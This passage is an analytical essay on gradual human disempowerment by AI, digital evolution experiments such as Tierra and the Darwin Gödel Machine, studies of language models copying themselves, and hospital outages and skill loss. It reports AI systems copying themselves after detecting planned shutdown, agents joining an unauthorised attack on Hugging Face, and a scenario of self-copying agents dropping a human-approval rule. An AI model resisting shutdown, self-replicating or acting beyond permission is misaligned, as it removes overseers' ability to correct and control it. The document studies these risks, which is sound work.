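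States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and Kulveit and colleagues think such investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. Even a dictator depends on police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated weapons and surveillance would let a government act without their consent. If AI also interpreted the law, it would replace officials who can now bend a rule when applying it would be cruel.

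The argument about culture is explicitly evolutionary. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and some spread at the expense of the people who hold them, as parasites do. An ideology that kills its followers soon has nobody left to spread it, which has limited the harm such ideologies do. AI systems can now write and pass on ideas, so a harmful ideology might survive longer without human followers.

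An early example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm. It is evidence that AI models can carry a cultural pattern, but people enjoyed spreading it, so it is not evidence that such patterns can spread without them.

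Competition would drive the change in all three areas, much as in Hendrycks's argument, because those who keep people involved would lose out to those who do not. Expectations could speed this up. If students think AI will soon do translators' work, fewer will train as translators, and publishers will have fewer to hire even if the AI turns out worse than expected.

### Which side depends on the other

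Warnings about dependence usually concern how much people need computers. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about how little the institutions that use AI might need people, and a simple bargaining model shows why both matter. Suppose that people and institutions together produce 100 units a year. If they stopped cooperating, people could produce *p* units alone and the institutions *q*. A standard solution by the mathematician John Nash gives each side what it could get alone plus half of whatever is left, so people receive

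$$p + \frac{100-p-q}{2} = \frac{100+p-q}{2}.$$

If *p* and *q* are both 30, people get 50. Now suppose people forget how to manage without AI, so *p* falls to 10. If the institutions come to need people just as much, *q* also falls to 10 and people still get 50. But if AI lets the institutions run almost without people, and *q* rises to 70, people get only 20. Even if people had kept their old skills and *p* had stayed at 30, they would get only 30.

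People's reliance on AI therefore weakens their bargaining position only to the extent that the institutions do not rely on them as much in return. The numbers are invented, and neither side bargains as a single party. The model also covers only power that comes from being able to walk away. That includes strikes, which lose force as *q* rises, but not votes, which count the same whether or not anyone needs the voter's work. So anyone making the argument has to explain why voters would not use the state to protect everyone.

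### How a change in one area weakens resistance in the others

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the links between the economy, culture and the state can harm people as easily as protect them. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, and the resulting laws and attitudes would help them replace more workers.

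Measures that protect people in one area can also leave them more vulnerable in another. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them from taxes on AI, they depend more on the state and it depends less on them. If the state then regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they hear about the state. Giving voters more direct control of the government would counter that, but it would also give media that sway voters more influence over what the government does.

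These dangers are real, but the same links between areas can also protect people. Prosperous voters can elect governments that keep them prosperous, and public opinion eventually turned against tobacco. The historical examples show that harm can spread from one area to another, but they don't show that this is the usual outcome.

### Losing influence and losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich, and may become richer, but have less influence over what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet even their basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

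Suppose people direct 90 of the 100 units that an economy produces. Decades later it produces 10,000 units, of which people direct 200. They are more than twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90 per cent to 2, and most of the rest goes on data centres and calculations that nobody asked for. This is relative disempowerment, and whether it becomes absolute depends on what people need to buy. Films and medical advice might cost almost nothing. But if land and electricity go to the highest bidder, people with 2 per cent of the spending may get about 2 per cent of the land, which may not grow enough food. The argument then depends on a limiting resource, as in Korinek's model. Kulveit and colleagues add that producers might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because people would be such minor customers.

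Only this economic form of absolute disempowerment directly threatens people's survival. Kulveit and colleagues also use the term for a culture that people cannot follow and a state that treats them as a nuisance, either of which could make people miserable without killing them. They compare people in an economy they cannot understand to cattle on an industrial farm, although such cattle are fed and sheltered.

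As an example of relative disempowerment, they cite the Indigenous cultures of North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. The comparison describes the result well, but it is a poor guide to how people might lose influence gradually and peacefully, because those peoples came to live within modern states largely through conquest.

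The word "existential" can mislead here, because Kulveit and colleagues apply it to any permanent loss of humanity's potential, even one in which everybody lives comfortably. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and say that the last could happen while people survive and prosper.

### How far the oil-state comparison holds

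Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, usually from oil. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a government can listen to its citizens less, since it does not need to tax them and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Drago makes the comparison central to his case in *The Intelligence Curse*. He argues that employers and governments cater to people who make them money, so a government that can raise its people's earnings by building schools will build them.

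*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that states will lose their reason to look after citizens if their revenue comes from taxing AI rather than workers, so they should pass a tax on AI now, while they still have that reason. The timing makes sense, but a successful tax on AI would itself give the state an income that does not depend on its citizens' work.

Norway doesn't fit the comparison well. Drago lists it as a rentier state beside Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, but it is a rich democracy. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) treats Norway as a counterexample because it puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions built while a state depends on its people can survive when it depends on them less. However, Norway still taxes wages and needs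 teachers and soldiers.

Oil makes a government less independent of its people than AI might. Oil revenue can replace citizens' taxes, but oil cannot run a police force or a ministry, whereas AI might run both. Oil states also sell to countries full of workers and consumers, and there would be no such customers if AI had replaced workers everywhere. On the other hand, an oil field can fund a government for decades, while an AI company has to keep improving its product or lose its customers, so a state that relied on AI revenue might still need some of its most skilled people. The oil states are good evidence that a government can neglect people whose taxes it does not need, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat people it did not need for anything.

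### Whether people could take a function back

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people might become unable to reverse their growing dependence on AI. In this scenario, AI first writes emails and handles paperwork, then runs projects, and later runs departments and supply chains. Once AI-run businesses set the pace, everyone else needs more AI to keep up, which makes them still more dependent on it.

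Hendrycks and colleagues call the next stage irreversible entanglement. People lose the skills to run things themselves, and essential services can no longer work without AI. Shutting AI down would take away people's livelihoods, and the harm from doing so keeps growing. Armies face the same problem, because one that gave up AI would be no match for one that kept it. People end up with little authority after many decisions that each saved time or money.

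Hendrycks and colleagues compare this AI infrastructure with the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But people have not lost control of the power grid by depending on it, because they can still change it. Engineers can replace a power station, regulators can cap prices, and voters can replace the government that appoints the regulators.

A more useful test is whether people could take back a particular function without unbearable hardship. Sienicki and Sienicki take roughly this view. They say that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still have real decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They consider the loss of influence permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore it.

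Suppose a town council lets an AI decide claims for housing support. In the first month the old clerks still work in the building, and the council could put them back on the job for £50,000. Ten years later the clerks have retired, the AI has rewritten the rules at such length that nobody reads them, and rebuilding the office would cost £5 million. If the council considers only money, it will tolerate mistakes until they cost more than going back, which means up to £50,000 at the start and up to £5 million ten years later.

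The council passes this test and keeps its influence if it can switch to another company's AI and check that the new one works better, even if it could no longer go back to deciding claims with human clerks alone. It has a serious problem only if every alternative is too expensive or disruptive to bear. Outages and studies of skill loss give some idea of how much expense and disruption to expect.

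*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink so subtly that people give up authority before anyone detects the loss, and that the concept still needs a formal definition. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount it spends unsupervised, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would be useful, but they do not measure whether people can reverse AI's decisions. One company might let AI make nearly all its decisions but be able to cancel any of them, while managers at another might sign decisions that they neither understand nor dare to refuse.

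### Whether owners, voters and obedient AI would protect people

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages might disappear but argues that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. Davidson also sees no reason why competition would lead to AI systems owning property, since an owner can let an AI invest unsupervised and still keep the profits.

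He therefore expects most people to lose influence to a small number of other people. He guesses that a future in which AI reliably does what people want but everyone still loses influence is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. If he is right, the main contest is among people, and those without shares could still lose their influence.

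Kulveit replied that someone can own something in name without controlling it. Officials have collected customs in the English monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings could decide how to spend the money, but today's king cannot. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after defying Parliament. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of slow, peaceful loss of power, but it still supports Kulveit's narrower point about ownership and control.

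Kulveit also noted that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered, correctly, that this is already true. But a worker who loses her savings can earn more, unlike somebody who lives entirely on investments. Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, use the money to give everyone capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year, although a later government could still change the law.

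Davidson's other main question is why presidents and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. Kulveit thinks this misjudges large organisations, whose nominal leaders often serve the institution more than they direct it. He expects a government's AI to follow the institution's interests, and says an AI loyal to the president personally would create a different problem, dictatorship. Davidson asks why the leaders would not notice and change the system's goals. They probably would try, so his objection is fairly strong for leaders. It is much weaker for ordinary citizens, who have no such access to the AI.

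The discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* has a similar gap. One participant argues that the problem would disappear if AI were corrigible, meaning that it accepted correction from people, but then it would matter a great deal whose corrections the AI accepted.

Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. He is right that delegation can benefit the person who delegates, as when a patient follows a good doctor's advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, likewise treats deference as harmful only in some cases, such as when it leaves people with a distorted view of reality or value judgments that are not really their own. The study warns that teams of people and AI could have this problem and still outcompete people working alone, so that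 important work drifts away from what people value.

Davidson himself supplies part of the best case against his view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and many smaller ones selling to customers who prefer flattery. Truthful systems lose sales, and people adopt beliefs that justify giving AI free use of more resources. Those who object are a shrinking minority. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. People survive in it, which is one reason they do not try harder to stop the process. He finds it harder to believe that everyone could die this way, because people would probably see that coming and try hard to prevent it.

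### Resistance, and whether this is evolution

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out politics. In their account, the feedback loops all make matters worse and citizens are mostly passive. He expects organised resistance from workers who lose their jobs and from others who resent AI, perhaps against a rival bloc whose livelihoods depend on AI. The Luddites broke looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers later attacked threshing machines, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide decline in human influence less likely.

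This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance may not succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers' strike had force because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. They also think AI surveillance could let a government predict and stop unrest before it grew. The resistance Jedlička describes would therefore have its best chance while employers and armies still need people.

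Economic competition is less like evolution than it sounds, because companies do not ordinarily reproduce. If five of ten bakeries automate and the other five close, the bakers still lose their jobs, so the economic argument works without evolution. It does require competition strong enough to overcome people's foresight, which is more likely when there are many competitors. Thousands of bakeries would find it hard to agree to keep their bakers. A few governments and AI companies might reach a similar agreement, as Davidson argues, unless they could not verify each other's promises or agree on how to share the gains.

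Culture comes closer to biological evolution because people and machines copy ideas, but people still choose some of the ideas that spread. For example, Kulveit and colleagues report that AI companies now usually modify their public models to keep Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, from reappearing.

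## Experiments with software that copies itself and evolves

Sydney relied on people to spread it, but some software copies itself. Researchers have built small digital worlds in which programs copy themselves and nobody chooses which ones survive, and computer worms have spread without permission for decades. In each case, it matters who controls the copying, whether copies inherit differences from their parents, and whether people lose anything.

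### Tierra and its parasites

The best-known digital world is Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes programs that compete for memory, which Ray likens to living space, and for processor time, which he likens to energy. The memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray started with one program of 80 instructions that could only measure and copy itself. About 375 programs soon filled the memory. Tierra then deleted programs to make room, usually the oldest first, though programs that made errors were deleted sooner. It also introduced random copying mistakes, which affected roughly one new program in 20.

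Ray's programs varied, inherited their differences and left different numbers of copies. His settings influenced which programs survived, but he did not choose the survivors himself. When every program got an equal amount of processor time, small programs had an advantage because they had less to copy. When he favoured large programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

Ray had not planned for parasites, but they usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took his laptop well under an hour to run. Arms races then developed between the parasites and their hosts.

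1. The original program marks its own end with the pattern 1110 and the start of its copying routine with 1100. A single mistake changes the 1100 to 1110. The program now takes the start of the copying routine for its own end, measures itself as 45 instructions long, and leaves the routine out of its offspring.
2. The 45-instruction offspring cannot copy itself alone. But programs in Tierra can run each other's code, though they cannot overwrite it, so the offspring uses a neighbour's copying routine. It has become a parasite.
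3. Some programs of 79 instructions turn out to be immune. They no longer keep a record of their size and location, so a parasite that runs their code loses its own record, as a text in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, explains. Immunity has a price, because the host has to measure itself again before every copy.
4. A parasite of 51 instructions, descended from the 45-instruction one in a single step, manages to live alongside the immune hosts. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and all of them failed.
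5. A new program of 80 instructions exploits the parasites. When a parasite runs its copying routine, the routine replaces the parasite's measurements with its own, and the parasite's processor spends the rest of its time copying the other program. Ray calls this program a hyper-parasite. It drives the parasites extinct.

Once hyper-parasites had taken over, some of their descendants became shorter by relying on similar neighbours to help them copy themselves. Cheats only 27 instructions long then settled between these neighbours and took their processor time. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that one of these thefts was like a neighbour rewiring your electricity supply to the house next door while you kept paying the bill.

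The 45-instruction parasite depends entirely on its hosts, but it also competes with them, since both need memory and the parasite copies faster. The dependent party is therefore the one that gains, the opposite of what Butler assumes in his letter. But when hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copying routine to use one, so they die and the hosts recover.

Parasites could help some hosts survive. With mutation switched off, Ray ran hosts of 20 sizes together, and only eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite, 15 sizes of host remained after 35 million. The parasite may have held back the hosts that would otherwise have crowded out the rest.

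The programs harmed no one because Ray had confined them to a simulated computer, where they were no more dangerous than a text file. He worried that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might be hard to eradicate, but he doubted that they would evolve much, because almost any random change to such code breaks it. He had designed Tierra's language, which has only 32 instructions, so that altered programs would often still work. Tierra is therefore strong evidence that selection can produce exploitation in software without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence about software that wasn't designed to evolve.

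Evolution can also remove what a designer put in. Researchers gave Avida, a later digital world of the same general kind, a program based on a design by the mathematician John von Neumann. In this design, a machine contains a description of itself, follows the description to build its offspring, and then copies the description into the offspring. Cells use DNA in much the same way. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, reports that the program tended to degenerate into one that simply copied itself, presumably because the more elaborate method brought no advantage there. Stepney also concludes that nobody has yet produced virtual life that meets all her requirements, which include pursuing its own goals and adapting without limit. Decades of digital evolution have therefore not led to anything like a general intelligence.

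### Worms and viruses

Computer viruses and worms have been copying themselves onto other people's machines for about four decades. Viruses attach themselves to other files, while worms spread without needing a host file. In 1988 a worm by the American student Robert Morris slowed down thousands of computers, largely because it copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly. In 2017 the WannaCry worm forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Once released, such a program can copy itself without anyone approving each copy, and its author may be unable to stop it.

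Very little of the improvement in computer viruses and worms seems to have come from inherited random variation. Ray wrote in 1991 that they were capable of replication "but fortunately, not evolution", and his explanation still looks right. A random error in a worm's code usually stops it from working, so selection has nothing to favour. Boudry notes that some viruses alter their own code as they spread. However, programmers wrote the rules for these changes, which generally disguise the virus without giving it new abilities. Better worms mostly come from programmers who study earlier ones and reuse the parts that worked, which is a kind of inheritance and selection that relies on a person in every generation.

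Tierra's programs evolved without harming anyone, while computer worms have done a great deal of harm with hardly any evolution. How much harm a self-copying program does therefore depends much more on where it runs and what it does there than on whether it evolves.

Because of this history, Boudry expects no permanent winner in an arms race with feral AI. Defenders learn to recognise a new virus long before it reaches every computer, and then attackers write another. He thinks feral AI could threaten human existence only through a "fast takeoff", in which an AI with a small advantage improves itself so quickly that it wins before anyone can respond.

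The history of malware is somewhat reassuring, but it is mostly a history of people fighting people. Both sides worked at human speed, and many attackers wanted their victims' computers to keep running so that they could steal from them. A program that evolved by itself would not have that reason for restraint, though it would still need working computers. Tierra also shows that an arms race can end with one side winning. The hyper-parasites, which were on the hosts' side, exterminated the parasites, and a new conflict followed.

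A takeoff could upset Boudry's inference without being very dramatic, because the outcome depends on how fast the program spreads compared with how fast people respond. If a program doubles its number of copies every hour, one copy becomes 64 if defenders take six hours to stop it and about 17 million if they take a day, provided there are enough suitable computers. An AI that could rewrite itself might also avoid the problem that has kept worms from evolving, since it could make changes that are likely to work instead of random ones.

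Defenders can stop many outbreaks by disconnecting machines, but this becomes harder when a hospital or a power company depends on those machines every minute. Today's capable AI models cannot spread as easily or as quietly as a small worm because they are large and need expensive hardware, though both of these conditions could change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An AI system that rewrites itself already exists in a limited form. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a single coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it read, edit and run programs. The name refers to the Gödel machine, an older theoretical AI that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

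The system keeps an archive of agents. In each cycle, it picks a parent from the archive, usually one that has scored well but has few offspring so far. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, then on more tasks if it does well. It discards any agent that can no longer edit code and adds the others to the archive, even if they score lower than their parents.

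After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other things, the agents had learned to view and edit files in smaller pieces, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

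Keeping weaker agents helped. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A version of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse, and so did one in which the original agent made all the changes. The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the run had not used, the original agent's code scored 19 per cent and the best agent's code scored 59.5 per cent.

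The agents inherit differences, and the ones that score well tend to have more offspring. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because people set the benchmarks, and he is right about this version. People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and for entering the archive, and the agents could change neither. The rule for choosing parents makes agents that already have many offspring less likely to be picked, whereas in Tierra success means having many offspring. The agents ran in isolation with strict time limits. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues paid for the computing. They found no harmful behaviour, and nobody outside the experiment lost anything.

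Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-improvement could make an agent less safe while its score goes up. Breeders who select cows only for milk yield run a similar risk of making other traits worse.

Later systems leave less of the process to people. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one that judges an agent partly by the success of its descendants, which is closer to how biologists think about fitness. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes others in which the agents can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. This gives people less control over how variation arises, but they can still stop the process as long as they choose the goal and pay for every copy.

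### Language models that copy themselves

Other experiments test whether AI systems can make the copies themselves. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 AI systems to copy themselves to another device (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). A system succeeded if it made a separate working copy that could do everything the original could. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer, to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

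The systems had permission to use the target device, and in the main test they copied themselves because the researchers asked them to. Pan and colleagues also report that in some cases a system working on another task copied itself without explicit instruction after detecting that someone intended to shut it down. The researchers mainly used models with published weights, because a copy that relies on a company's server stops working when the company turns off the server. The experiments took place in a test environment, so they do not show how long a copy would last elsewhere.

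Newer evaluations have had mixed results. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that also tests whether copying can continue across different computing environments, found significant obstacles, including models' difficulty keeping track of earlier information. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) placed 21 AI agents in realistic work situations without telling them to replicate, and found that the risk was widespread but depended heavily on the situation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) measures whether models can copy themselves onto computers without permission, but not whether they tend to try. Since models improve quickly, a failure in 2025 is weak evidence that later models will fail too.

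Even exact copies could harm people if there were enough of them. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) write in *Robot Evolution* that robots that reproduce might become numerous enough to use up local space, energy and raw materials. They suggest allowing robots to reproduce only in central facilities that people can shut down. This restriction would be much harder to enforce for software, which can reproduce on any sufficiently powerful computer.

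Exact copying does not produce evolution. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies the file containing its weights passes on no new variation. An AI agent may also pass on instructions, memories and tools, which could differ from copy to copy, but the tests of self-copying did not track these differences across generations.

Hintze therefore tried a method of reproduction in which mistakes can occur. Each language model writes out a program that trains a new model on the program's own text, so that the new model learns to write it out too. Any mistake in the text is a mutation. In the first version, 17 of 60 offspring had mutations, and all 17 failed to reproduce, much as Ray would have expected. Hintze then added lines that could change without breaking the program, and gave each of 100 tiny models the same limited amount of computing. A model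 that used less computing for its own training could have more offspring, but only accurate copies were likely to work. The next generation was a random draw from all the offspring.

Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. By then, two mutations that improved copying had spread to every surviving line. Nobody chose which models survived, so this was natural selection among language models, although Hintze had designed their environment and isolated it from other computers. The models had only about 27,000 parameters at the start and could do little besides copy themselves.

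Selection can also stop evolution. In another experiment, the models copied their weights directly and made small random changes to them. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, but 12 survived because a mutation had disabled the line of code that made the changes. From then on, they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. Software, unlike any organism, can copy itself without errors, which is a good reason to doubt that self-copying AI would automatically become an evolving species.

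If the copying did stay imperfect, traits that were not selected for could be lost. Hintze gave one line of models a short story that had no use, and over 300 steps the story lost its title and shrank by 40 per cent. This weakens the hope that escaped AI would stay as friendly as feral dogs. Mutations could gradually remove docility even if selection never acted against it, unless docility helped the escaped systems to spread or depended on something that did.

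None of this would be easy for a capable model. Hintze also had a small language model, with 600 million parameters, train its own successor. After about two days of training on a powerful rented processor, the successor could reproduce the copying program almost perfectly, but on standard tests it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze thinks large models that compete for computing power and energy are still far off. He did not test one plausible shortcut, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy a little further on material that it inherits and varies.

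About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 after exchanging messages, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale without permission, but it is not evidence of inheritance or selection.

### What the first case would look like

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inherited variation, but people control the copying. The systems in Pan and colleagues' tests copy themselves, with no known inherited variation. Hintze's tiny models copy themselves and inherit variation, but only in a sealed world. The first real case of the ecosystem scenario would be an AI system outside such a world whose copies made further copies without anyone's approval, inherited differences, and became more or less common because of those differences.

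Suppose a company abandons a project but leaves some AI agents running, and each one starts a copy of itself whenever a server is idle. The copies inherit a file of instructions. A copying error deletes the instruction to wait for a person's approval before starting another copy. Agents with the shorter file reproduce sooner, so a few months later nearly all the agents have it, without any person or agent having intended this.

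An investigator would have to rule out other explanations. If a programmer had been replacing the old file with the new one, this would be breeding. If the short file had taken over in only one data centre, it might have been luck, because an agent that happened to have it could have arrived first. Luck would be a less likely explanation if the short file took over in eight separate data centres that each started with equal numbers of both kinds of agent. If each kind had an even chance of winning, that would happen only once in 256 times. Records showing which agent had started each new agent would strengthen the case further.

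The harm to people would then depend on what else they needed the servers for. Agents running on idle machines would mostly waste electricity, but those running on a hospital's machines could interrupt patients' care.

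## What outages and skill studies show about dependence

Hospitals have lost their computers several times through failures that did not involve evolving agents. These outages resemble Jeon's experiment on amoebae, in which he removed their bacteria and observed what happened. The effects of an outage depend on how much people lose while the system is down and how long they can manage before the loss becomes serious.

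### Two outages

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that protects organisations' computers against attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a faulty update to millions of Windows machines at once, and those that installed it crashed. Nobody could repair them over the internet, so someone had to fix each one in person. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, some factories and ports briefly shut down, and large hospitals cancelled planned operations.

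Hospitals have the best records of the CrowdStrike outage, partly because a group in San Diego happened to be scanning American hospitals' internet services every few hours to spot ransomware attacks. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 per cent, had services that stopped responding. One type of scan found 128 failures on the day of the outage, compared with about six a day in the previous fortnight, so ordinary faults explain little of the total.

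The researchers examined 1,098 failed services and judged that 239 were directly involved in patients' care, such as those giving access to medical records and scans or monitoring unborn babies. More than half were either unrelated to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Among the disruptions they could time by scanning internet addresses, 58 per cent ended within six hours and about 8 per cent lasted more than two days.

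These figures describe computers, and Tully and colleagues did not count delayed diagnoses, injuries or deaths. Hospitals may have worked around records systems that appeared offline from outside, and crashed bedside machines may not have been visible from outside at all. Hospitals do have fallbacks, usually paper forms and telephone calls, but they often prepare for them badly, and medical errors become more likely when staff use them.

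The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, in its northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. Several copies of one program update the list of addresses. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists at the time, then deleted the list in use. This left the database without an address, so nothing could make a new connection to it, and the software could not repair the error.

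Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours. But the system that manages AWS's physical servers had meanwhile lost contact with many of them. It tried to register them all again, but this took so long that the attempts expired and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines selectively until the queue cleared. Most services were back to normal after 14.5 hours, though some customers' data systems took 28 hours.

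People who phoned companies that used Amazon's call-centre service got busy tones or silence. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Some customers had no reason to suspect that they depended on Virginia. For about an hour and a half, users of Amazon's data-analysis service Redshift in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because a defect made the service use a system in Virginia. AWS reports the disruption in hours and error rates and does not estimate what customers lost.

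The simplest fallbacks worked best. Rented servers that were already running kept running. Customers who kept live copies of their database in another region could use them, although the copies lagged behind. Some automatic fallbacks did harm. The customer support site switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users. A safety system that withdraws faulty equipment also withdrew working equipment until engineers turned part of the system off. Afterwards the company switched off the address software worldwide until it could fix the flaw, so it could evidently manage without it for a while.

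### What a short outage leaves untested

Both failures show that people depended on a particular service. They also suggest that the service was helping, as in the growth equation, because losing a competitor would not force anyone to cancel an operation. But everyone soon got the same system back, and most other computing kept working in the meantime. The staff who repaired crashed machines still had telephones, electric light and computers that did not run Falcon. No outage has removed nearly all computing for long enough to show whether people could live without it, as Butler imagined them trying to live without any tools.

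As with the amoebae, a short interruption can hide dependence, here because people can postpone much of what they cannot do. Suppose a hospital normally performs 40 operations a day but manages only the ten most urgent during an outage. After one day, 30 patients are waiting. If the hospital can then fit in five extra operations a day, it catches up in six days. After a 24-day outage, 720 patients are waiting and catching up takes almost five months, by which time some of them will have become urgent cases. The patient numbers are invented, but the length of the outage is realistic. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure, puts the average hospital downtime after a successful cyberattack at more than 24 days.

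An outage can also exaggerate dependence, because it comes without warning. With five years' notice a hospital could print forms, hire clerks and drill its staff, and would probably lose far less than it did on 19 July. Anyone applying the reversibility test to a town council or a hospital needs to know how hard that planned change would be, which an outage does not show.

Whether the change is planned or sudden, people can take over from computers only if they know how to do the work. The CrowdStrike repair needed someone at each affected machine, and the AWS repair needed engineers who could work out an unfamiliar problem. If relying on computers makes people lose these skills, or keeps them from learning them, outages will become harder to recover from.

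### Whether experienced doctors lose a skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this kind of AI. They looked only at colonoscopies the doctors did without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The margin of error for this fall of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

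Something other than lost skill might explain the finding. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, and the patients or the season may have differed. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI on patients they thought likely to have growths, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer growths to find. The review calls the finding an early signal, and its search found no other study that directly tested for this kind of loss.

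A Norwegian trial later tested for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

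| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Individually, six doctors did worse after using the AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. An earlier study had found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is helping. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's markers might search less carefully on a day without them, then recover the habit once the AI is gone for good. That would be a lapse of attention, which is easier to correct than a lost ability.

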